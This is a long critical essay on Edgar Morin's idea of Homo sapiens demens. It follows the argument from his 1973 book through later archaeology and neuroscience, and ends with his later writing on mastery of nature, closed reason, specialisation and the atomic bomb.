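# Edgar Morin's "Homo sapiens demens" and human hubris as a source of technological risk

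## Edgar Morin and the argument of his 1973 book on human nature

Edgar Morin (1921–2026) was a French sociologist and philosopher who held that no single discipline can explain human beings. He grew up in Paris as Edgar Nahoum, the only child of Sephardic Jews from Salonica, and took the name Morin in the wartime Resistance. The Communist Party expelled him in 1951. By then he had a post at the CNRS, France's national research centre, which classified him as a sociologist and let him study what he liked, including death, cinema, a small town in Brittany and an antisemitic rumour in Orléans. His main work, *La Méthode* ("The Method"), came out in six volumes between 1977 and 2004. It sets out what he called complex thought, a way of studying things through their connections, including those between opposites. Schurmans and Luengo Gonzales note in *Biography Edgar Morin* that he called himself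 a "humanologist". He died on 29 May 2026, aged 104.

The idea of *Homo sapiens demens* comes from *Le Paradigme perdu: la nature humaine* ("The Lost Paradigm: Human Nature"), which Morin published in 1973. *Sapiens* is Latin for wise and *demens* for out of one's mind. Morin thought that our species deserves both words, and that nobody can remove the madness and keep the wisdom.

### How the book came about

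Morin had wanted to build a science of the whole human being since *L'Homme et la mort* ("Man and Death", 1951), but had not managed to. One reason was that his early work, as Gómez García (1996) points out in *La construcción de la antropología compleja*, often refers to the human species but makes little use of biological research. That changed in 1969, when the Salk Institute, a biological research centre in California, invited him for a stay that ran into 1970. There he met the molecular biologist Jacques Monod and read about information theory and cybernetics, the study of control and feedback.

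In 1972 Monod and Morin brought about thirty biologists, physicians, anthropologists, historians and psychologists to Royaumont, near Paris, for a meeting on the unity of man. Morin later called it a turning point, according to CNRS News' *The long intellectual journey of Edgar Morin* (2021). Palaeontologists were then pushing human origins much further back, and at the meeting the psychologists Allen and Beatrice Gardner described how they had taught sign language to chimpanzees. Morin read a paper called "Le paradigme perdu: la nature humaine". The social psychologist Serge Moscovici suggested that he turn it into a book, as Gauthey, Dorne and colleagues (2009) recount in *Edgar Morin et la complexité*. The book was an early offshoot of *La Méthode*, whose general introduction Morin wrote in September 1973.

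Delorme (2018), in *Edgar Morin et l'aventure du siècle*, quotes two press reviews from June 1973. The historian Emmanuel Le Roy Ladurie praised Morin for entering territory that no French sociologist had dared to enter, and the sociologist Jean Ziegler credited him with the first coherent theory of a new, total anthropology. Delorme adds that the turn to biology distanced Morin from his friends Georges Balandier and Jean Duvignaud, because it reminded people of sociobiology, the attempt to explain social behaviour by natural selection.

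### What came before sapiens

Morin argued against a two-part view of human beings. The first part defined culture by its opposition to nature, so anyone who looked for the roots of human society in animal life was accused of "biologism". The second presented *Homo sapiens* as a "reasonable technician", in the words of the publisher of the Spanish edition, *El paradigma perdido*. On this view, a gap separated the ape from the human. Researchers looked for a missing link to fill it, and sapiens appeared with intelligence, tools, language and society already in place. Solana Ruiz (1996), in *Bioculturalidad y homo demens*, the fullest step-by-step account of Morin's argument, remarks that this made it very hard to say where any of these had come from.

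Morin began his reply with animals. Researchers observing baboons, macaques and chimpanzees in the field had found ranks, roles, friendships and rules where earlier writers saw a horde under one dominant male. A young Japanese macaque dropped a tuber in the sea, found it clean and pleasantly salted, and made a habit of dipping its tubers. Other young macaques copied the habit, though the old ones did not, and within a generation it was the custom of the group. Jane Goodall's chimpanzees sometimes hunted together, walked upright and shaped twigs to fish for termites. In the laboratory, the chimpanzee Washoe learned signs from the Gardners, and another, Sarah, learned to reason with written tokens. Morin combined Washoe's "I" with Sarah's "think" to make an ape's version of Descartes's "I think".

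The evidence from signing apes has not held up well. From 1979 on, the psychologist Herbert Terrace and others argued that these apes mostly imitate their trainers and do not build sentences. Morin's argument does not depend on this evidence, since he needed only some continuity between ape and human societies, which the field studies show.

He then filled this gap with hominisation, the long biological and cultural process by which earlier primates became human. As the forest shrank and the savannah spread, some primates moved into the open and stood upright, which freed their hands, with their opposable thumbs, to make tools. Hunting favoured cooperation and planning. Fire softened food, so jaws could shrink and leave room for a larger skull, and a hearth gave hominids somewhere safe enough to sleep deeply and dream. Morin refused to single out any of these changes as the main cause. He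 argued that each altered the conditions for all the others, though the growing brain linked them all.

In Morin's account, brain and culture developed in a loop. A more complicated social life favoured mutations that made the brain more capable, which in turn allowed social life to become more complicated still. Childhood lengthened, giving the young more years to learn and leaving adults with some of the playfulness and emotion of children. Morin's formula was that the human being is cultural by nature because natural by culture. He attributed a simple spoken language to *Homo erectus*, half a million years before sapiens, partly because of the marks that brains had left on the inside of fossil skulls. He therefore thought it more sensible to say that language made man than that man made language.

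Much of this account is dated. Researchers later found fossils of upright hominids in wooded settings, which complicates the savannah story, and anthropologists have for decades criticised the idea that men hunted while women stayed near the shelter. Nor can anyone infer speech from the inside of a skull with much confidence. But the order of events has held up well. Stone tools and life in organised groups are both far older than our species.

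### Burial, painting and the imaginary

Morin writes that man was already "socius, faber, loquens" (social, a maker, a speaker) when sapiens appeared (p. 107 of the French edition, quoted by Ihler in *Fécondité et originalité du concept d' « Homo demens »*). In his view, sapiens added burial and painting, which earlier writers had treated as unimportant or as an uplifting sign of spirituality.

Morin began with burial, drawing heavily on his 1951 book on death. He took graves as evidence that people knew they would die and refused to accept it, and he read Neanderthal graves as signs of a belief in rebirth or survival. He described the human attitude to death as combining recognition that we are mortal, horror at the fact, and the conviction that life somehow goes on. The recognition and the conviction don't cancel each other, so people mourn a man as dead and also lay out food for him. Morin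 compared this to a hysteric's performance, except that the performer sincerely believes in it. In his account, myth and magic grow out of this contradiction, as ways of overcoming a death that nobody can actually escape.

In Morin's account, painting opened an exchange between the mind and the world. A word or an image makes an absent animal present to thought and gives it some power over the person thinking. People also project dreams, myths, magic and images onto the world around them, and may take them for real. Morin calls this whole realm the imaginary. Dreams had existed long before painting, but in his view they now extended beyond sleep into waking life.

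An animal with fixed responses reacts automatically to a signal. Human beings have fewer fixed responses, so they have to interpret the signal and then choose among several possible responses, and they can make mistakes at both steps. Morin called this a zone of uncertainty between the brain and its surroundings, and he considered it a permanent source of error. The same freedom to interpret and choose also lets people invent. His explanation of how the brain's organisation makes both error and invention possible is the most ambitious part of the book.

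### What Morin meant by demens and hubris

The other half of the argument concerns feeling. Morin wrote (pages 121–122 of the French edition) that sapiens brought a "véritable éruption psycho-affective", a true eruption of emotion, and with it hubris, from the Greek for excess or lack of measure, which he spelled *ubris*. He was arguing against the notion that humans became cleverer as they became calmer.

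Morin's examples are bodily. He conceded that laughter and tears may well be older than sapiens, but thought their violence and instability probably are not. People laugh until they cry, and sobbing can turn into crazed laughter. Sexual desire is no longer confined to a season. People seek ecstasy through drink, drugs, dance and ritual, and poorly controlled aggression leads to murder and massacre. Morin described human dreams as sprouting in every direction like a bush. Ihler compares them with the dreams of cats, of which about 80 per cent concern hunting small prey and the rest concern defence or food.

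On the larger scale the result is disorder. Contrary to the usual view, Morin claimed that there is less disorder in nature than in humanity. Demorgon (2008), in *Avec Morin, du cosmos à l'humain*, quotes him as saying that once societies with a recorded history arose, hubris broke loose in struggles for power, wars, torture and extermination, which expressed a disorder that had been in sapiens from the start.

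In the 1973 book, hubris means an eruption of feeling, desire and violence. Most people who use the word about technology today would mean the ambition of an engineer who builds what he cannot control. If anything, the book separates hubris from technology, because toolmaking is older than sapiens and hubris arrived with sapiens. Morin later came to treat the wish to master nature as a danger in its own right, but reading the 1973 definition as a warning about machines requires a further inference.

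The definition itself comes at the end of a long portrait of an anxious, drunken, loving, furious creature who knows about death and cannot believe in it. In Solana Ruiz's quotation, from page 131 of the Spanish translation, Morin says that we give the name madness to the conjunction of seven things:

- illusion
- excess
- instability
- uncertainty between the real and the imaginary
- confusion of the objective with the subjective
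- error
- disorder

Since sapiens shows all of them together, he concludes, we have to see *Homo sapiens* as *Homo demens*.

Morin's definition of madness is closer to a stipulation than a psychiatric diagnosis. It is so broad that a person who cries at a film and misremembers the plot would partly meet it. Most of the list concerns mistakes about what is real, while excess and instability concern passion. These are different failings, and a person can have either without the other. For example, a calm person may be completely deluded. Morin joined them because he traced them to a common source in the brain, so using one word for both is only as well justified as that claim.

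He also did not mean that people are sometimes sapiens and sometimes demens. On pages 125–126 of the French edition he rejects any neat opposition of reason and madness, and asks us to lay another face, both different and identical, over the serious, hard-working face of *Homo sapiens*. Ihler makes the good point that *Homo faber* names something people can do and helps to predict what they will do, whereas *Homo demens* implies that we do not know what they are capable of.

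Ihler goes further and doubts that Darwinian selection can account for such a creature, since it should have eliminated an animal that wastes its strength on drink, dance and ritual. That conclusion is too hasty, because some of what Morin classed as excess may have been useful. The evolutionary psychologist Robin Dunbar, for example, has argued that laughing, singing and dancing together bond large groups, a benefit that would be worth the effort.

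### The archaeology since 1973

Morin could credit burial to sapiens because he counted Neanderthals as sapiens, as did many anthropologists at the time, who called them *Homo sapiens neanderthalensis*. Most anthropologists now regard Neanderthals as a separate species, although one that interbred with ours. The graves he relied on therefore belong to a related species, while the paintings are the work of our own. According to Solana Ruiz, Morin had in mind the cave art of the Magdalenian, a late Ice Age culture that arose some 20,000 years after the Neanderthals had disappeared. Morin treated the graves and the paintings as evidence of a single breakthrough, although they came from different populations and very different dates.

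The evidence for Neanderthal burial looks fairly secure, at least at some sites. William Rendu and colleagues re-excavated La Chapelle-aux-Saints, in south-western France, where a Neanderthal skeleton was found in 1908. In *Evidence supporting an intentional Neandertal burial at La Chapelle-aux-Saints* (2014), they argued that the pit was not a natural hollow and that the human bones lacked the weathering and animal damage seen on nearby bison and reindeer bones, as expected if somebody had covered the body quickly. Harold Dibble and colleagues replied in 2015 that natural processes could still explain the find. Most specialists accept that some Neanderthals buried some of their dead.

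The meaning of the burials is much less certain. The best-known sign of ceremony was pollen around a skeleton in Shanidar Cave, in Iraq, which the excavator Ralph Solecki took for the remains of funeral flowers. Later researchers suggested that burrowing rodents or nesting bees had carried it in. A pit without grave goods is evidence of care for a body, and perhaps of grief. Morin goes further and infers a belief in survival after death, which is a guess and the weakest step in this part of his argument.

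The evidence for Neanderthal art is more contested, and nobody has found a Neanderthal picture of an animal. In *U-Th dating of carbonate crusts reveals Neandertal origin of Iberian cave art* (2018), Dirk Hoffmann and colleagues dated mineral crusts that had formed over red markings in three Spanish caves. A ladder-like sign, a hand stencil and some painted rock formations came out at more than 64,000 years old, well before any known modern humans in Iberia. Randall White and colleagues replied in 2020 that the method can make crusts look too old, because water may wash uranium out of them. Finger-drawn lines on the walls of La Roche-Cotard, a French cave whose entrance had been closed by sediment by about 57,000 years ago, give the Neanderthal case some independent support.

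Morin's sentence about what sapiens brought into the world no longer holds as written, unless "sapiens" still includes Neanderthals. The rest of his argument is compatible with the change. He allowed in a footnote that many of these traits might already have existed in outline in *Homo erectus*, so his argument did not depend much on an exact starting date. Neanderthals also had brains as large as ours, and if they too buried their dead and marked their walls, the natural conclusion on his terms is that they were also demens. His description of how people deny death does not depend on Neanderthals either, since his 1951 book drew on myths and rites from recorded history.

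Burial by *Homo naledi* would be a worse problem for Morin's argument. This small hominid lived in southern Africa roughly 300,000 years ago and had a brain about a third the size of ours. Lee Berger and colleagues argued in *Evidence for deliberate burial of the dead by Homo naledi* (2023) that *naledi* dug graves for their dead deep in the Rising Star cave system. The journal's reviewers found the evidence inadequate, and María Martinón-Torres and colleagues rejected the claim in print the same year. In 2024, Kimberly Foecke and colleagues reanalysed the soil data and found nothing that distinguished the supposed graves from the surrounding sediment. Berger's team has since revised and extended its case, but the dispute continues. On present evidence, the sceptics have the stronger case. Morin's argument can easily accommodate a first grave dug by another large-brained species, but a grave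 dug by *naledi* would mean that concern for the dead could arise without the oversized brain he blamed for our madness.

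## How the same brain produces reason and delirium

Morin traced human delirium to four features of the brain that he thought human intelligence also depends on. Solana Ruiz takes them from pages 151–152 of the Spanish translation. First, people have no sure way to tell what happens inside the mind from what happens outside it. Second, the genetic programme that fixes other animals' responses has weakened in humans. Third, reason, emotion and drive have no stable hierarchy. Fourth, consciousness is weak and mostly stays at the edge of mental life instead of directing it.

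### Imagination and perception

In Morin's account, when a person sees a tree, the brain builds an image from the signals that reach the eye and projects it onto the world, rather than receiving a copy of the tree. The brain also builds and projects dreams and daydreams. Perception differs in that the outside world constrains it and the brain holds the perceived scene steady in space and time. But nothing in the image itself shows where it came from, which is why a hallucination convinces the person who has it. Morin makes the strong claim that the brain has no internal mechanism for telling outer stimuli from inner ones, or waking from dreaming (page 147 of the Spanish translation). Logic, practical tests and other people can expose a mistake, but in his view they never rule mistakes out.

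*Why do we need imagination–reality monitoring?* (Dijkstra, Fleming and Shea, 2026) makes the best modern argument for the benefit, though it does not mention Morin. To work out in their head whether a couch will fit through a door, a person needs what they have learned from moving real objects. A separate system for imagining would need a full copy of that knowledge, which is possible in theory but very wasteful. Reusing the perceptual system avoids the waste but creates the risk of mistaking the imagined for the real.

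Psychologists have known about this risk since at least 1910, when Mary Cheves West Perky asked people to picture objects on a wall while she secretly projected images of the same objects onto it. All of them mistook the projections for their own imagination. Dijkstra and Fleming ran a modern version online in *Subjective signal strength distinguishes reality from imagination* (2023). In each of ten trials, participants looked at flickering visual noise, imagined stripes tilted left or right, and rated how vivid they were. On the tenth trial, real stripes slowly appeared in the noise, just strong enough to detect, tilted either the same way as the imagined ones or at right angles to them. The researchers then asked whether real stripes had been on the screen. They could ask this only once per person, because anyone who suspects that stripes may appear starts looking for them.

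The analysis covered 272 people. When the real stripes had the same tilt as the imagined ones, 41 per cent said the stripes were real, against 25 per cent when the tilts differed. People who judged matching stripes real also rated their imagery as more vivid, at 3.12 on a five-point scale against 2.16. In a second experiment, with 339 people, no stripes appeared, but 40 people still reported them. These people also had more vivid imagery than the others.

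Dijkstra and Fleming compared three explanations. If the brain kept the two sources apart, it would make no difference what people imagined. If it subtracted its own imagery from what the eyes deliver, as Perky's result suggests, people should be less likely to call matching stripes real. The results fitted a third model, in which the brain adds the two together:

P = V + αX

Here V is the strength of the imagery, X is the strength of the signal from the eyes, and α is a weight. A person judges the stripes real if P exceeds a threshold.

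In 2025 Dijkstra, Thomas von Rein, Peter Kok and Fleming put 26 people in a brain scanner for a similar task. Scientific American's *How the Brain Tells Imagination from Reality* reports that people were more likely to say an absent pattern was there if they were imagining the same one. According to *Perceptual metacognition beyond confidence* (Nakamura and Lau, 2025), the judgement depends on signals in the fusiform gyrus, a visual region on the underside of the brain, and higher regions monitor those signals.

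Morin's sentence was too strong, because the brain does have a mechanism for telling the two apart. But the mechanism seems to rely largely on how strong a signal is, which is a poor guide to where it came from. David Hume proposed something similar in 1739, claiming that people experience vivid appearances as real and faint ones as imaginary. *Imagery* (2026) objects that vividness can't be the only clue, since people can vividly picture impossible objects and can often move an image around at will. That is fair, but images also come uninvited, so control doesn't settle the matter either. Morin's argument requires only that no clue be decisive, which the experiments support.

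These experiments support the claim only for faint stripes in visual noise. Morin also used "imaginary" for beliefs, such as the belief that a dead parent lives on, that don't involve mistaking a mental picture for a visible one. The experiments don't bear on those beliefs.

### Loose programmes and mental noise

Morin blamed the decline of fixed responses for many human errors, but he thought it also made room for what he called aptitudes, such as finding solutions, planning towards a goal and combining things in new ways. These aptitudes are still innate in one sense, because genes build the brain that has them.

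Fixed responses cause mistakes too. A frog will snap at almost any small dark thing that moves past it, and will even swallow a lead pellet, but it is bad at learning from its mistakes. The benefit of loose programming is therefore a little different from the one Morin described. Loose programming adds new kinds of error, but it also lets people notice an error and change their behaviour.

Long childhoods help the same brain produce both reason and delirium. Solana Ruiz puts the newborn human brain at 23 per cent of its adult size, compared with 70 per cent for a chimpanzee. In 2006, Jeremy DeSilva and Julie Lesnik put the figures at about 30 and 40 per cent, so the difference is real but much smaller than Morin's generation believed.

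Morin called a brain of this kind hypercomplex. A hypercomplex system has few fixed programmes, a weak hierarchy and little central control, so it depends heavily on communication among its parts. This loose organisation lets it reorganise itself easily but also makes it prone to disorder. Ihler quotes Morin's description of "un certain état de désordre permanent" (a certain state of permanent disorder) and adds that such a system normally runs close to crisis.

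He described much of this disorder as "noise", a term from information theory for random disturbance in a signal. In the brain it consists of stray memories, half-formed images, dreams and crossed messages between regions. Demorgon traces the idea that noise can be useful to the cybernetician Heinz von Foerster and the biophysicist Henri Atlan. Von Foerster illustrated it with a box of magnetised cubes. Shaking the box makes the cubes collide at random, but the magnets hold together those that meet with attracting faces, and a structure gradually forms. If the box is shaken too hard, the cubes don't stay together. In Morin's version the stray images correspond to the shaking, and the aptitudes to the magnets.

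Waking minds do seem to be noisy in this way. Researchers at the Paris Brain Institute studied people as they fell asleep, and Neuroscience News reports that they found four kinds of thought, one of them bizarre, vivid and spontaneous. All four occurred both in light sleep and when people were fully awake.

It is harder to show that the noise helps people invent things. In 2021 Célia Lacaux and colleagues gave people number problems with a hidden shortcut. Eighty-three per cent of those who had dozed for at least fifteen seconds in the lightest stage of sleep found it, compared with 30 per cent of those who had stayed awake. A German group reported in 2025 that the benefit came with somewhat deeper sleep. Neither result shows that a dream image supplied the answer.

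### One image, two outcomes

The chemist August Kekulé told an audience in 1890 that he had found the structure of benzene while dozing by the fire. Chemists knew that benzene has six carbon and six hydrogen atoms, but not how they fit together. In the dream, Kekulé saw rows of atoms twisting like snakes, until one seized its own tail. He woke and spent the rest of the night working out what would follow if the carbon atoms formed a ring. He told this story twenty-five years after publishing the structure, and some historians doubt that he had the dream. Even so, it is a good test case for Morin's mechanism.

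The noise in Kekulé's dream was the joining of two unrelated things, chains of atoms and snakes. Kekulé then turned the picture into a claim that other chemists could test. In a symmetrical ring all six positions are alike, so replacing one hydrogen atom should give only one product and replacing two should give three, which is what chemists found. The test also exposed a mistake, which Albert Ladenburg pointed out. Kekulé's ring had alternating single and double bonds, so two neighbouring carbon atoms might share either kind, and replacing two hydrogen atoms would give four products instead of three. In 1872 Kekulé revised the theory, proposing that the bonds keep changing places. In 1890 he advised his audience to learn to dream, but to test their dreams with a waking mind before publishing them.

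Suppose another man has the same dream and wakes up certain that it was a message. He also works out what follows from it, perhaps very cleverly. But when an experiment gives the wrong number of products, he decides that somebody tampered with it, and when a friend doubts him, he concludes that the friend is in on the plot. His logic may be valid, but no result can now change his mind, a condition Morin later called closed reason. Being among other people doesn't necessarily prevent this, because if he joins a sect that worships snakes, everybody around him will confirm what he already believes.

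### Emotion and the three-layer brain

Morin relied on the American neuroscientist Paul MacLean for the claim that reason does not command emotion. MacLean divided the brain into three layers of different evolutionary age: a reptilian core for basic drives and aggression, an early mammalian layer for emotion and memory, and a recent cortex for logic. Morin wrote in 1973 that evolution had reworked the older layers, and that nobody could analyse one of them apart from the whole. In the third volume of *La Méthode*, he described an unstable, rotating hierarchy in which emotions or drives can take over reasoning, and reasoning can also use them. Desires and fears benefit thought by supplying it with material and giving people a reason to think.

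Morin later admitted that most brain researchers dismissed MacLean's model. He kept using it because he thought it showed that humans had outgrown their animal inheritance without losing it.

The modern case against the model is stronger than that concession suggests. In *Your Brain Is Not an Onion With a Tiny Reptile Inside* (2020), Joseph Cesario, David Johnson and Heather Eisthen explain that evolution modified the same basic brain regions in different ways in different lineages, rather than stacking new layers on old ones. All vertebrates have these regions, including a counterpart of the cortex. Today's reptiles are our distant cousins, and their brains have kept evolving too. Cesario and his colleagues found that twelve of fourteen introductory psychology textbooks that discussed brain evolution got it wrong. They also reject the popular conclusion that self-control means a new rational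 brain restraining an old animal one.

The weaker claim, that reason does not rule emotion, still holds. In the 1990s the neurologist Antonio Damasio described patients with damage to the lower front of the brain who scored normally on intelligence tests but had lost much of their emotional response and made ruinous decisions about money and work. That fits Morin's view that thinking needs feeling. But Hume had already argued, without using anatomy, that reason serves the passions.

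Without a surviving reptilian brain inside the human one, this part of Morin's argument no longer explains why humans should be madder than other animals, since emotion also sways a rat's choices. Even his idea of a rotating hierarchy assumes three distinct parts, and the brain doesn't seem to divide up that way. The explanation for what is peculiar to humans has to come from the rest of his argument, mainly from how much people imagine and how little their genes determine their behavior.

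### A consciousness that comes late

Solana Ruiz mentions the weakness of consciousness but does not analyse it. Morin returned to the point in 2001, in a passage that Cortès reproduces in *La « Méthode » d'Edgar Morin* (2008). He wrote that our consciousnesses are under-developed and could come to control our acts and thoughts better, but could also regress.

Good evidence supports this weakness. In *Confidence ratings do not distinguish imagination from reality*, Dijkstra, Mazor and Fleming (2024) asked people how sure they were of what they had seen, and found no sign that they had insight into when they confused imagination with reality. In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues asked people to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and sometimes secretly handed them the other one. People noticed at most about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed one, many explained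 why they had preferred the face they had rejected.

The benefit is that the brain can do a great deal without conscious supervision. A pianist who attends to every finger plays badly, and Kekulé probably wouldn't have seen his snake if he had been vetting each image as it came. Morin thought that human talent depends partly on this exchange between the conscious and the unconscious.

This is the least convincing of his four pairings. It explains why much mental work has to happen without conscious attention, but not why people are so bad at reviewing the results. Better review would not obviously require a sacrifice elsewhere, and Morin's hope that consciousness might develop suggests that he thought so too.

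### Madness as the price of wisdom

Morin called the relation between sapiens and demens dialogic, meaning that they oppose each other and also need each other. Their conflict continues, whereas in a compromise each side gives something up, and in Hegel's dialectic, at least as teachers usually present it, a higher stage absorbs the conflict. Demorgon cites Morin's example from physics, where Niels Bohr accepted that wave and particle are contrary notions and that physicists need both. Dreaming and testing have much the same relation in Kekulé's story, since his dream was free of the rules he applied in testing, and he needed both to arrive at the ring.

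On page 154 of the Spanish translation, Morin writes that the madness of sapiens lies in the failure of its controls, and its talent in never being wholly confined by any of them, whether they come from the surroundings, logic, genes or culture. He therefore concludes that madness is the price of wisdom. A really new idea can look very much like a delusion, so any check strict enough to stop every delusion in advance would also reject some strange truths.

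The striped patterns give a simple model of this. With a higher threshold for calling something real, fewer people will report stripes that aren't there, but more will miss stripes that are. In the 2023 experiment, 59 per cent of the people whose imagined stripes matched the real ones had already missed the real ones.

But the trade-off holds only as long as the evidence stays the same. If the real stripes are brighter, both kinds of error become rarer. Better instruments, repeated experiments and independent observers can do the same for beliefs. So Morin had good grounds for saying that delirium can't be removed entirely without loss, but that doesn't mean people must live with as much of it as they have now. Von Foerster's cubes need some shaking, but nobody knows how much disorder a mind needs. A severe psychosis usually destroys far more than it creates, and treating one need not mean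 losing any ideas. In the passage Cortès reproduces, Morin himself asked in 2001 whether people could keep their madness without sinking into it, which he would have had no reason to ask if the amount were fixed.

The writer Arthur Koestler had drawn a different lesson from MacLean six years before Morin's book. In *The Ghost in the Machine* (1967) he argued that evolution had connected the old emotional brain badly to the new reasoning one. He blamed this fault for the human record of mass killing, and thought that nuclear weapons could make it fatal. Koestler called creativity and pathology two sides of one medal, but he treated the pathology as a defect in construction and hoped that chemists would find a drug to correct it. On Morin's view, a drug that tightened the brain's controls could reduce invention as well as massacres. The collapse of MacLean's model also damages Koestler's argument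 more than Morin's, because the defect that Koestler wanted to repair depended on that model.

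## How human excess makes technology dangerous

Koestler argued directly from a fault in the brain to nuclear war. Morin's argument was less direct. In 1973 he had described hubris as an eruption of feeling that appeared long after the first tools. To explain how humans could endanger themselves with machines, he needed further ideas about nature, reason, the sciences and the unintended results of actions. He developed these in separate books and articles, mostly from 1980 on.

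### Man as master of nature

In *Terre-Patrie* ("Homeland Earth", 1993), written with Anne Brigitte Kern, Morin connects human madness with technology. We can't yet control our own nature, he writes, and its "madness impels us to mastery over nature" even as we lose our self-control. He then calls humans *Homo sapiens demens* and asks them to renounce their yearning for omnipotence.

Morin attacked the idea of mastering nature in 1980, in the second volume of *La Méthode*. Gosselin (2022), in *La ciencia según Edgar Morin y la desacralización de la razón*, quotes him calling the conquest of nature a barbarous myth that degrades whoever degrades nature. Morin reasoned that controlling something creates dependence on it, much as a predator depends on its prey.

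Morin treats the myth of human mastery as fairly modern. In *Au-delà des Lumières* ("Beyond the Enlightenment"), he writes that man took God's place as the subject of the universe, and that Descartes, the naturalist Buffon and Marx all gave science the task of mastering nature. This is a little unfair to Descartes, who wrote in 1637 that people might become "like" masters and possessors of nature, and was thinking chiefly of medicine.

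In *The two humanisms*, an article for Le Monde diplomatique, Morin (2015) distinguishes this myth from another tradition also called humanism. The first humanism, which Morin wants to disappear, almost deifies man and gives him a limitless right to use everything else. The second began with Montaigne, who called every man his compatriot and condemned the conquest of the Native Americans, and it led to the Declaration of the Rights of Man. Morin adds that adult white Western men long kept its benefits for themselves. He attacks mastery but not human beings, since he wants to regenerate this second humanism.

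Controlling nature and believing that it exists only to be used are harder to separate in practice than in theory. In *Terre-Patrie*, Morin says that we have to strike a deal even with viruses. But vaccination had already wiped out smallpox, which the World Health Organization declared eradicated in 1980. This was clearly mastery of nature, and it did a great deal for the equal dignity of human beings. Morin's criticism is more convincing against the belief that nature exists only to be used than against control as such.

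### Closed reason

In the Kekulé example, the man who explains away every failed experiment is reasoning in a closed way. Morin (1990) gives a general account of such reasoning in *Science avec conscience* ("Science with Conscience"), a revised edition of a 1982 book. In a chapter from 1982, he defines "rationalisation" as building a complete and coherent view of the world from partial data or a single principle. Every deduction can be correct even if the starting point is absurd.

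In another chapter from 1982 he calls this "une logique close et démentielle", a closed and demented logic. When reality doesn't fit, a person who reasons this way denies it or forces it to comply. Morin gives the concentration camp as the extreme case. He says rationalisation has the same ingredients as reason, but someone using reason accepts that it can't absorb everything.

Morin thought that planners had begun to treat society as an artificial machine, with central command, specialised parts, a strict hierarchy and no disorder. This is almost the reverse of the hypercomplex brain he had described in 1973. As an example from industry, he cites Daniel Mothé, who studied the Renault factory and found that production would have stopped if everyone had followed the instructions to the letter, so the workers had to cheat the system to keep it running. Trade unions use the same fact when they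 work to rule.

Excess now means something different. The human being Morin described in 1973 sobbed, drank and killed in a rage, whereas the planner may be calm. Both mistake their own ideas for reality, a trait on Morin's original list. The word *démentielle* recalls *demens*, but the 1982 chapters trace this madness to the history of Western reason since the seventeenth century rather than to the brain.

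### Divided knowledge

Also in 1982, Morin argued that specialisation makes knowledge both advance and regress. Each discipline learns more about its own objects, but nobody can combine the results, and he thought that such mutilated knowledge always leads to harmful practice. Many scientists, he wrote, sort the world into a pure science, a technology that people can use well or badly, and a wicked politics that corrupts both. This lets them blame politicians without asking what part their own work plays. The power that research creates is spread across many laboratories until governments and firms concentrate it.

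Morin made the same argument at the age of 102 in *The Progress of Knowledge Has Led to a Regression of Thought* (2024), published in Le Monde that January. He claims that scientific and technological progress has caused the worst regressions of the age. His examples are the scientific organisation of Auschwitz, the atomic bomb and the ecological crisis. He argues that dividing knowledge into separate disciplines has made thought blind.

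"Caused" is too strong, and Morin himself says only that progress made Auschwitz and the bomb possible. Even that claim fits the bomb, which needed new physics, better than it fits Auschwitz. The killers at Auschwitz relied on railways, card files and a pesticide on sale since the 1920s, and their purpose came from Nazi ideology, which is a much better example of closed reason than of scientific progress. The ecological crisis doesn't fit the argument about disciplines well. Specialists such as Charles Keeling, who began measuring carbon dioxide in the air over Hawaii in 1958, first made the danger visible, and since 1990 an international panel has regularly combined specialists' findings for governments. Emissions kept rising, so there must be some cause besides fragmented knowledge.

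### The ecology of action

Morin's principle that people lose control of the actions they start goes back to his student days. According to the biographical article *Edgar Morin*, he learned from Georges Lefebvre's lectures on the French Revolution that decisions often lead to the opposite of what people intended. Le Moigne (2009), in *Pragmatique et Epistémique sont inséparables*, dates the principle's name, "ecology of action", to 1980. Once someone acts, other people react, and others react to them, so the person who began the action no longer controls where it leads.

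Morin's standard example is the French aristocracy. The nobles pressed for a meeting of the Estates General to recover privileges that the crown had taken from them under Louis XIV. The Estates General met in 1789 and set off the revolution that destroyed the nobility as a class.

This principle applies even without madness, because a kind and sensible person's actions also escape their control. Someone who believes in mastery is probably less likely to watch for this, though. The results aren't necessarily bad, and in 1982 Morin pointed out that preparing for war can sometimes keep the peace by intimidation. The principle becomes frightening when an action is too large for anyone to correct afterwards.

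### Who connected these ideas

Morin himself linked madness to the wish for mastery in 1993. *Au-delà des Lumières* comes closest to bringing all the relevant themes together, since it covers mastery, reason turned into a myth, closed disciplines, nuclear weapons and the pair *sapiens* and *demens*. But Morin uses *demens* there to correct an abstract picture of the human being, not to explain the weapons.

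Morin also treats mastery and sovereign reason as two products of the same period and does not derive one from the other. He traces specialisation to the split between mind and matter, which he blames on Descartes, and his ecology of action applies to anyone who acts. So it is the reader who constructs a chain from delirium to mastery, then to closed reason, blind specialists and runaway results. Morin prefers to describe a circuit in which science changes technology, technology changes society and the state, and society and the state fund and steer science. This circuit has no starting point and does not include human madness.

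### The atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is a good test of the chain because Morin often returned to it and historians know its story in detail.

In 1982 Morin wrote that scientists manipulate things to find out what is true, but that this purpose is reversed once industry and the state take an interest, and knowledge becomes a means of manipulation. Nuclear fission fits this pattern well. In December 1938 the chemists Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, working in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons in the hope of making heavier elements, and found the much lighter barium instead. They were not trying to make a weapon, but less than seven years later a bomb using the same reaction destroyed Hiroshima.

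A wish for mastery only partly explains why physicists built the atomic bomb. Many of them were refugees from Hitler and were afraid that he would get one first. The problem itself also attracted them. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory at Los Alamos, told a hearing in 1954 that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it, and argue about its use only after it works. Morin called this the imperative to know for the sake of knowing. He thought that it had a limit, the point at which knowledge brings general death, and that scientists had crossed it without noticing.

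Scientists at Los Alamos were much more open to revising their methods than to reconsidering the purpose of their work. In 1944 the staff learned that their plutonium gun design would fail, dropped it and reorganised the laboratory around another method. By the end of that year Allied intelligence had found that Germany was nowhere near a bomb, which removed the original reason for building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat is the only scientist known to have left the project on grounds of conscience, and the others continued. In *Rationalité et rationalisation*, Morin (1996) remarks that people come to find rational whatever has lasted, even if it would once have seemed demented. He wasn't writing about nuclear weapons, but his remark may also apply to the nuclear powers' arsenals, which held about 70,000 warheads by 1986.

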